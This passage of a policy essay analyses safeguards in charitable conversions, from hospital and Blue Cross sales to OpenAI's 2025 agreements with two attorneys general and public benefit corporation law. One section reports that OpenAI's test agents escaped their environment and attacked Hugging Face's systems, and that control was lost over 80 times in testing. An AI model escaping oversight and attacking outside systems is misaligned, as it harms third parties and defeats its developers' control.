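- Buncombe County, which includes Asheville, asked to join the attorney general's case, and the court refused.
- Several local governments sued HCA under antitrust law instead. They settled, and Mission agreed to put $1 million into a fund to help people with medical costs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HCA reaches settlement agreement in North Carolina antitrust lawsuit*.
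- A judge refused to let a separate antitrust suit proceed as a class action, as North Carolina Health News' *Antitrust lawsuit against Mission, HCA hits roadblock* (2026) reports. That makes it much harder for people with small individual losses to sue.
- The state treasurer, Dale Folwell, tried to join an antitrust suit on behalf of members of the state's health plan. Stein's department rebuffed him, according to the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer (2024).

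Folwell blamed Stein for approving the sale in the first place. More generally, an attorney general who sues over a broken promise may be admitting that the promise was badly drafted, so the official best placed to sue can also have a reason to wait. Stein did sue, but nearly five years after the sale and while he was running for governor. Jones reported in *New Attorney General Says He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court* that Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, had heard that some of HCA's lawyers hoped he would drop the case. Jackson kept it going, but a different election result might have ended it.

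The court's opinion lists seven lawyers for North Carolina and six for HCA, so the state did not lack lawyers once it decided to litigate. But a case that occupies seven lawyers for years leaves fewer for other work, and most broken promises will look less serious than this one did.

Attorneys general did better in disputes over who owned the assets, because courts could settle those from documents. New Jersey's attorney general said the state's Blue Cross insurer had charitable obligations. The insurer sued, lost in 1997, and then gave up its plan to convert. In Kansas, the Blue Cross insurer went to court to establish that it owed the public nothing, but a judge ruled in 2000 that it had held charitable assets from the early 1940s until 1969. According to Consumer Reports, the insurer then settled by paying $75 million into a new health foundation, eight years after it had stopped being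 a nonprofit. In Georgia, where a 1995 law had helped the Blue Cross insurer avoid the issue, consumer groups had to sue to recover anything.

### What the lasting safeguards had in common

Four features might explain why some safeguards lasted: no expiry date, measurable terms, independent funding for the monitor, and a penalty the company fears. The evidence can't show how often safeguards work, because it comes from only a handful of well-known cases, and cases usually become well known because something went wrong.

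The lack of an expiry date seems to matter most. The refusals still protect insurers more than twenty years later, while the promises at Steward and Detroit ended on schedule even though the hospitals' patients still needed them. An open-ended promise could force a company to keep running a service that nobody needs, but officials could deal with that by letting the owner ask for permission to stop instead of setting an end date in advance.

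Measurable terms made promises easier to enforce, but they also directed effort towards whatever was measured. Detroit got the buildings it was promised. Steward spent the money it had promised to spend, but still went bankrupt.

The case for independent funding is weaker than it looks. Dogwood has its own money from the sale, but it reported possible breaches only after Stein had to sue on its behalf. Massachusetts monitored Steward properly for five years without preventing what came next. A monitor can only report on promises that exist, and someone else has to act on the report.

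Penalties probably matter a great deal. WellPoint and Anthem could not acquire the insurers they wanted without regulators' approval, and Vanguard would have owed money if it had stopped building. Under the Mission contract, the worst HCA faces is an order to do what it had already agreed to do.

| Safeguard | Case | Did it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Blue Cross of Kansas, 2002 | Yes | Sale needed approval, and the court accepted the evidence on premiums |
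| Refusal and new directors | CareFirst, 2003 | Yes | Sale needed approval, and the legislature also changed the board |
| Tough terms during review | Blue Cross of North Carolina, 2003 | Yes, though a 2023 law allowed a new structure | Insurer withdrew |
| Promises monitored by the state | Caritas Christi (Steward), 2010 | Until they expired | Short terms, with no lasting limit on selling the buildings |
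| Promise to spend $850 million | Detroit Medical Center, 2010 | Largely | Measurable, and partly backed by a note |
| Promise to keep hospitals open | Detroit Medical Center, 2010 | Until 2020 | Ten-year limit |
| Promise to continue services | Mission Health, 2019 | In dispute, awaiting trial | Undefined terms and no financial penalty |
| Conditions after bankruptcy | Verity Health, 2018–2020 | Old conditions removed, new ones attached to two later sales | Judge allowed sales free of earlier obligations |
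| Lawsuit over charitable assets | Blue Cross of Kansas, 2000 | Yes, $75 million recovered | Court could decide ownership from the insurer's legal history |

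## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general and their first year

OpenAI needed the support of two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, in 2025 because some of its investors could take back billions of dollars if the restructuring failed. Jennings and Bonta used that pressure to obtain promises about who controls the company and how its directors decide on safety. About a year later, both had subpoenaed OpenAI, and Bonta had also sued it under laws that apply to any business in California.

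### Who controls the company

The California Department of Justice's agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit is a 28-clause memorandum dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's statement of no objection contains many of the same promises, judging by the Delaware Department of Justice's published summary. OpenAI Group is not a party to the California agreement in its own name, so if the company broke a promise, the state would probably have to enforce it through the nonprofit, which controls the company.

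That control depends on a special class of shares, called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of shares that can vote on directors
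- change its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N shares

These rights make it hard for investors to take control by rewriting the rules, but they do not cover prices, products, lobbying or the choice of chief executive. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman. Today OpenAI Group's board would make that decision, and if the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

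The Foundation has also lost a right that was important to its original purpose. OpenAI used to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Not for Private Gain points out that the nonprofit could therefore have decided not to commercialise AGI at all, if that was best for humanity. Under the new structure, the Foundation can only object on safety and security grounds or change the directors.

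The Foundation's board may even give up the Class N shares, which carry most of its control. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the rights of its shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review the proposal. The attorney general has no veto, so the state would have to go to court to stop the change, probably within three weeks.

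### When shareholders can remove directors

The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors as "sole," but not its power to remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation had the sole power to do both. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

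The Foundation also votes, so the two-thirds threshold is harder to reach when it opposes a removal. If every share has one vote and the Foundation holds a fraction *f* of the shares, the other shareholders need (2/3)/(1 − *f*) of the remaining votes.

| Foundation's share | Support needed among all other shares |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 22% | 85% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 10% | 74% |

At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft held 27 per cent, so nobody could have removed a director whom both Microsoft and the Foundation supported. If OpenAI lists its shares, many small shareholders will not vote, and a vote of 85 or 90 per cent will be practically out of reach. Reaching that level becomes more realistic as OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

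Investors who voted out a director could not choose the replacement, because the Foundation makes every appointment. On a board of nine, investors could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation could then appoint three more like them. Not for Private Gain still argues that the power weakens the Foundation, since directors may hesitate to put the mission first if they expect to lose their jobs for it. That concern is fair, but the vote is probably not investors' strongest means of pressuring the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman without any vote.

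The Foundation's rights can also protect the company's current leaders. If most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments would chiefly defend those leaders against large shareholders. Not for Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

### Decisions about safety and security

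Both states insisted that OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI cannot change it without the Foundation's approval.

It is hard to decide which decisions the rule covers. Suppose a competitor is about to release a new model, and OpenAI's managers want to release theirs in two weeks. The company's testers ask for six weeks, and the extra month would cost $500 million in sales. The directors must ignore the $500 million if they are making a safety decision, but may consider it if they are setting a launch date. The memorandum does not define safety and security issues, but it includes among them every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. The committee can therefore bring a launch date under the stricter rule by taking it up, provided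 that somebody tells the committee about the testers' request.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. Besides halting releases, it can require precautions and oversee safety practices while models are in development. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The public cannot tell how far that right goes, because the memorandum defines it partly by the committee's practice before the restructuring and partly by a September 2024 board resolution that Not for Private Gain describes as non-public. The attorney general must receive the contract and any important amendment to it, so at least one outsider can hold OpenAI to the terms.

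Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all of its board and committee meetings, and receives whatever information the company's directors get, including anything extra on safety. If managers keep a problem from the company's board, Kolter will not learn of it through this clause.

The company must also give the Foundation free access to its staff, research and models, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A determined board could use this access to give the committee a full-time team inside OpenAI. Not for Private Gain argues that part-time directors cannot oversee thousands of employees without such help, but the memorandum does not require it.

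OpenAI must also publish its Charter as the principles the company will follow. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is ahead. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not for Private Gain also welcomes it, but argues that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

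### No penalties, no monitor and no expiry date

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer gives that training with outside lawyers, although a company employee is an odd choice to teach directors to put the charity first.

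OpenAI has no monitor, not even a limited one like Mission Health's, and nobody else outside the company has the ongoing job of checking that it keeps these promises. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the few transactions that require 21 days' notice, so it cannot use this power to investigate a failed safety test. For everything else, the attorney general's staff have to rely on the meetings, the annual report and whatever they can find out themselves.

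If OpenAI breaks a promise, the state can take the company to superior court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine, so the most likely result, as with HCA at Mission Health, is an order to keep the promise.

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had given him all the material facts. If OpenAI hid something important, his successor could argue that the state is free to object after all. But a judge would be very unlikely to undo the restructuring now that investors have paid more than $100 billion for new shares. The state also reserved all its other rights, so it can still sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties under charity law.

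The memorandum does well on duration, the feature that seemed to matter most in health care. It has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. Unlike the promises at Steward and Detroit Medical Center, OpenAI's could outlast everyone who negotiated them. However, the clauses on control would stop mattering if the Foundation gave up its Class N shares, and a future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum.

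### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In a statement reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI said this would keep the mission and commercial success moving together and "avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because directors who know the business from the inside are harder to mislead, and two hostile boards could paralyse the company.

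The overlap between the two boards also means that directors appoint themselves. The Foundation's main power is to dismiss company directors who neglect the mission, but most of the people voting on a dismissal could be voting on themselves or their closest colleagues. Transformer added that the directors largely deferred to Altman.

OpenAI had promised to move a second Foundation director off the company's board within a year. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

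Christiano's appointment met Delaware's version of the promise, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. It may not have met California's, which calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer like Christiano does not count. This objection is technical. Christiano is probably a better safeguard than an existing director who resigned from the company's board, and Not for Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise.

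Campaigners published an *OpenAI Report Card* for the anniversary. The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on the company's board as well, including two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July. OpenAI could have put them on the company's board alone, which would have raised the proportion of directors without divided loyalties.

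The campaigners' other complaint about the boards concerns directors' own investments. Drawing largely on documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the report card lists these:

- **Cerebras**, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in it.
- **Helion**, a fusion-power company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion. It was in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI.
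- **Sierra**, an AI company run by Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board. Sierra is also one of OpenAI's business partners.

The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing, which is a stronger claim than the list supports. A director may own part of a supplier if the other directors know about it and make the decision without that person. The memorandum requires "robust" policies on conflicts of interest and a majority of OpenAI Group directors with no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but it lets OpenAI Group's own board decide which directors meet that standard. The list is a good reason for an independent review of how the board approved these deals. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's business interests before OpenAI goes public.

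The report card is less reliable on safety. It says the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources, but no clause does. Under a heading that says OpenAI has dismantled safety teams since the restructuring, it lists four teams, but OpenAI dissolved two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. The campaigners also object that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere is a bad sign but does not breach the memorandum.

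### Whether the committee used its powers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) called the incident the most significant test yet of OpenAI's new structure.

The committee could not use its power to halt a release, because OpenAI had not released the models. But its authority also covers the development of models and lets it demand precautions, so it could have insisted on safer testing in advance. According to Not For Private Gain, the trouble had begun two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which in principle gave the committee time to step in.

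In practice, the committee may not have known. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped earlier, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the managers did not know what their own systems were doing, a committee that gets its information from them had little chance of finding out.

The memorandum does not require the committee to publish its decisions or even record its reasons, so outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that questions OpenAI's staff closely and gets changes from one that approves whatever it sees. In 2025, Not for Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to require a written record of each important decision, made at the time and showing that the committee had considered only the mission. Keeping such a record would have taken little effort, and it would have been very useful after July.

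OpenAI responded to the attack by publishing detailed technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions, according to its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. It also wrote to California's governor to ask for stricter rules for all developers, including independent audits. The campaigners reply that OpenAI's own reforms are voluntary. Both sides are right, and the committee could make the reforms compulsory for OpenAI without waiting for a new law.

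### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny this and think OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

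Outsiders do not know what information the researchers shared, so they cannot tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, particularly leaks about security. But the three researchers also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, that would harm the committee even if every dismissal was justified, because Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors who depend on employees being willing to say that something is wrong.

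The memorandum has no clause protecting employees who raise concerns. On 3 August, before the dismissals, fifteen other attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI to make sure that nobody suffered for "protected whistleblowing activity", as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports. Alabama then subpoenaed the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. It presumably wanted witnesses, but the list could also frighten people who would rather complain in private.

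It is also unclear whether the company's directors could consider only the mission when deciding such a case. Dismissing an employee is normally a commercial matter, but dismissing someone for how they discussed a model's risks with an outside evaluator looks much more like a safety issue. A dispute of this kind could lead someone to ask a court where the boundary between the two lies.

### The states investigate

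Attorneys general all over the country took an interest in OpenAI during 2026, and most of them had no agreement with it.

| 2026 | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42 attorneys general | Investigation of user safety, data practices and child protection |
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's | Letter asking OpenAI to stop certain tests of hacking ability until it could run them responsibly |
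| August | Alabama | Subpoena about oversight and safeguards |
| Late September | California | Investigative subpoena |
| By 2 November | Delaware | Investigative subpoena |
| 16 November | California | Lawsuit |

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

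The Alabama Attorney General's Office responded to the attack sooner than the two states with agreements, announcing its subpoena in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) dates California's to the end of September, and Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported Delaware's in early November. California and Delaware may have got what they wanted at first through their regular meetings with OpenAI. But both eventually needed subpoenas, which they could have issued without any agreement.

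Enforcement also depends on who holds office. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for a wave of advertising in the state's Democratic primary for attorney general. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity, who are all of humanity, but only Delaware's voters elect the attorney general. A campaign in such a small state costs very little by the AI industry's standards. The memorandum has no expiry date, but that will not help much if a future attorney general does not want to enforce it.

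### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

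Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

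The first part of that reply has some support. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). A weakness that competitors share may still be unlawful, and its being common does not rebut the charge that OpenAI told the public its testing was under strict control.

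The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger the public. Neither law is about charities, and the caption does not cite the memorandum. Charity law could still come into the case, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on the violation of another law. But Bonta did not need charity law to sue, and he could have brought the same two claims against Google or Anthropic if their agents had done the same thing.

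One reason for leaving the memorandum out may be that OpenAI had not clearly broken it. OpenAI promised to have a committee with certain powers and a rule about how directors decide, and it has both. Neither is a promise that its tests will be safe. The clause on meetings is the closest to the dispute, because in it OpenAI agreed to provide "timely information about its operations". If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI may have fallen short of that. But a judge would have to decide how much information is enough, and could then only order OpenAI to provide more.

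A claim under charity law would also have been harder to prove. Bonta would have had to show that the Foundation's directors neglected their duty to supervise the company, which depends on what they knew and when. In an unfair-competition case he can focus on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true.

The general laws also provide for penalties, which the memorandum does not. The unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. An order to give up profits might cost OpenAI even more, though its profit from careless testing would be hard to calculate.

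Any payment raises a problem peculiar to OpenAI, because the Foundation is a defendant and a penalty against it would come out of money that the law reserves for the public. A $1 billion penalty against OpenAI Group would also cost the Foundation roughly $220 million to $260 million through its shares. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would avoid this problem and do more to reduce the danger.

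Evidence from the first year favours the regulation view over the conditions view. Bonta found it easier to sue under laws that cover every company than under promises he had spent a year and a half obtaining. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the promises were mainly meant to preserve the Foundation's control, and Christiano probably would not have joined the board without them. But no court has yet interpreted the mission-only rule or the committee's approval right, and their value will remain uncertain until a court does or the committee visibly stops something.

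### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its main early donors, tried to enforce its mission himself by suing Altman, Brockman and the company in federal court in 2024. He argued that he had given money to a charity that would develop AI for the public's benefit, and that the defendants had broken that trust and enriched themselves by building a business with it. OpenAI replied that Musk ran a competitor, xAI, and wanted to slow OpenAI down.

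Musk lost the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so it did not settle what OpenAI's founders had legally committed themselves to. A plaintiff has only a few years to sue after he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, five years before Musk sued.

That finding left open whether OpenAI had kept its promises to donors. An appeals court would have to overturn the finding on timing before anyone could decide the rest of the case. The finding also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case, and California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets.

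Donors can rarely sue a charity over how it uses their gifts. Musk got further than most could, but few others could afford what he spent. His case made public a good deal about the directors' investments. Federal court rules let his lawyers demand internal documents, and some of these became public at trial. The memorandum entitles the public only to an annual report that OpenAI writes about itself.

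## What benefit-corporation status requires and who can enforce it

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. OpenAI would remain one even if its agreements with the two states ended, and Anthropic has no such agreement. The status lets directors put a mission ahead of profit, but very few people can make them do so, and shareholders can vote to give up the status.

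### What Delaware's statute requires

Suppose a PBC makes insulin, its stated benefit is to keep insulin affordable, and its directors are thinking of doubling the price.

Delaware's statute, *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires the company to name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. A benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction in harm, for people or interests other than the shareholders, and the statute's examples range from religion to technology. Naming a benefit does not commit the company's property to it, so the insulin company can still pay dividends. A charity with the same purpose would have to devote everything it owned to that purpose.

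Its directors must then balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated benefit, but the statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A charity's directors could double the price only if that served the charity's purpose, for instance by paying for a second factory, and they could not count investors' gains. The PBC's directors may count those gains and decide that they outweigh the harm to patients.

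If someone challenges the decision, the statute protects the directors as long as they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not count as a conflict unless it would in an ordinary company. The directors owe no duty to people with diabetes. If they had no conflict, failing to do the required balancing does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of personal liability. Most Delaware companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, so these directors would probably pay nothing. A company can choose a stricter rule in its certificate.

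The company must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted the benefit. The directors choose both the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, so the insulin company could report how many patients it had trained to use its injectors and leave out the price. The company need not publish the report, whereas anyone can read the annual tax returns of most American charities. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020), outside evaluation is optional.

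Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of a company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $25 billion. If a company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million in shares is enough. That would be less than 0.0002 per cent of OpenAI at the same valuation, so going public would make it far easier to sue.

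But shareholders can lose money by winning. An investor with $2 million in shares who wins a ruling that lowers the share price by 10 per cent loses $200,000, plus any legal costs. An advocacy group could buy shares just to be able to sue, but to sue on the company's behalf, it would generally have to have owned them when the directors made the decision it was challenging.

An attorney general can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose. But attorneys general have no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit first, as Not for Private Gain told Jennings and Bonta in May 2025. OpenAI is unusual because one of its large shareholders is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns far more than the 2 per cent needed to sue, and the attorneys general supervise it. At a PBC without a charitable shareholder, they can use only the laws that apply to every company.

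Shareholders can also vote to end the duty. In 2020 Delaware cut the vote needed to drop PBC status from two-thirds to a majority of the outstanding shares, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). The board has to propose the change, and a company can set a higher threshold in its certificate. The same amendment made it equally easy to become a PBC, which the law firm WSGR describes as part of a trend because Delaware had already lowered that barrier in 2015. A charity's directors and members have no comparable option, because its assets remain charitable whatever they decide.

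Delaware also forbids a nonprofit corporation to merge with a PBC. A charity there can still sell its business to a PBC or, as OpenAI did, turn a subsidiary into one.

### The first ruling on a sale of control

The same Not for Private Gain letter called a PBC's obligation to its stated benefit "toothless in practice". Shareholders had never enforced it in any reported case since Delaware passed the law more than a decade earlier. The signers included a supporter of PBCs, the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff, who had written a book encouraging companies to adopt the form.

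Until July 2026, almost no case law addressed what PBC directors owe shareholders in a sale of control, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). In the case that changed this, the shareholders sued over money and accused the directors of neglecting the public benefit only late in the litigation.

The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students. In January 2025, the terms of its debts required it to have $17 million in cash by the end of the month. Two investment funds, which already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its shares, offered $20 million in return for the right to swap their debt for shares, eventually at $2.25 each. Investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021. The swap would raise the funds' stake to about 85 per cent and cut everyone else's from 74.5 to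 about 15 per cent. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), shareholders with nearly 30 per cent of the company sued the committee and the funds, and lost. Under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Judge Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty, because the statute requires them to balance price against other things.

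The shareholders could still have won by showing that the directors fell outside the statute's protection. They conceded that the committee had no conflict of interest. They complained that its financial adviser had not searched hard enough for a better offer, but Cook replied that this concerned only one of the three interests the directors had to inform themselves about. The decision also wasn't so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Cook wrote that the company would practically have to get nothing in return to meet that standard, and MPower got money it urgently needed.

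Late in the case, the shareholders argued that the committee had done no balancing, since no record showed any. Cook rejected this because they had alleged no facts to support it and had never used their right to inspect the company's records. A shareholder who cares about the mission can ask for the records before suing. The ruling also gives boards a reason to write little down, because a plaintiff will then find few facts to allege.

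Cook is a trial judge, so a higher court could disagree. The opinion leaves open whether judges should look more closely at PBC directors who sell control, and it does not address whether the deal was good for students. The money may well have kept the loans going, but nobody in the case had to prove that.

### What directors are free to do

The ruling supports the best argument for PBC status, which is that it allows directors to consider more than shareholders' financial interests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. The directors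 of a PBC could have taken such doubts into account.

Gadinis slightly overstates the contrast, because the board of an ordinary Delaware company can sometimes refuse a high offer if it believes the company will be worth more on its own. But the board must justify that refusal by shareholders' financial interests. Once it has decided to sell control, it cannot choose a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would be a more responsible owner. According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill" because it helps directors turn away a buyer who offers a good price but won't support the mission.

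This freedom could matter to an AI developer that has promised, as OpenAI did in its Charter, to help a rival instead of competing with it. An ordinary company's directors would struggle to show shareholders how such a promise would make them richer. A PBC's directors could say that keeping it served the stated benefit, and a court would probably defer to them.

Benefit-corporation status changes less in everyday business. Judges rarely second-guess any company's directors about prices or safety spending, and an ordinary board can nearly always argue that caution is profitable in the long run. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads the MPower ruling as confirming that PBC directors "can and must" balance competing interests, but the ruling leaves their freedom to do so much better established than their duty to. The same protection covers a board whether it sells to the highest bidder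 or refuses, so much depends on who picks the directors and what those directors believe.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supplement the default benefit-corporation rules. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, and a trust has the right to elect some of Anthropic's directors.

### Purposes, reports and investors

There is little research on how PBCs behave, and most of it predates the AI companies' use of the form. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the stated purposes of publicly traded PBCs and concluded that most were too vague and aspirational to have much legal effect.

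Anthropic's purpose is similarly vague. Its certificate commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Directors could cite that sentence to justify releasing a powerful model early, so that people benefit sooner, or holding it back. A more specific promise, such as releasing no model until outsiders had tested it, would limit their choices.

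*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Haskell Murray, 2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it examined had published the reports their states required. Many of these companies were small and new and may not have known about the requirement. Delaware's reports go only to shareholders, so outsiders cannot check compliance there in the same way.

Dorff, James Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), found that Delaware PBCs raised more than $2.5 billion between 2013 and 2019, much of it from ordinary venture-capital firms. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised far more. Investors may value the mission, or they may expect the status never to reduce their returns. The totals don't show which. Few PBCs are publicly traded. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all much smaller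 than the two AI companies. She adds that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives the board more power.

Lévesque compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three favour profit when it conflicts with their mission. Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal form, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary company. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that legal form has a large effect on everyday decisions, and the law gives little reason to expect one.

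### How xAI dropped the status

xAI started out as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Its stated purpose was to do material good for society and the environment overall, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada's rules on reporting are stricter than Delaware's, because a company has to assess its impact every year and publish the result.

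xAI gave up the status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports from CNBC's account of state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. The change was in a public register, but xAI did not announce it, and the press did not report it until August 2025. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among AI companies with the status. That same month, Musk's own lawyer described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing against OpenAI, apparently without knowing that it no longer was one, according to a news video on Dailymotion.

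Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose members helped write the Not for Private Gain letters, found the filings. It accused xAI of using benefit-corporation status for publicity and then abandoning it. It is an advocacy group, but the records support its account of what happened, though not its claim about xAI's motive. xAI also never published the impact reports that Nevada expects.

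Unlike a California charity that wants to become a business corporation, xAI needed no official's permission and owed the public nothing when it left.

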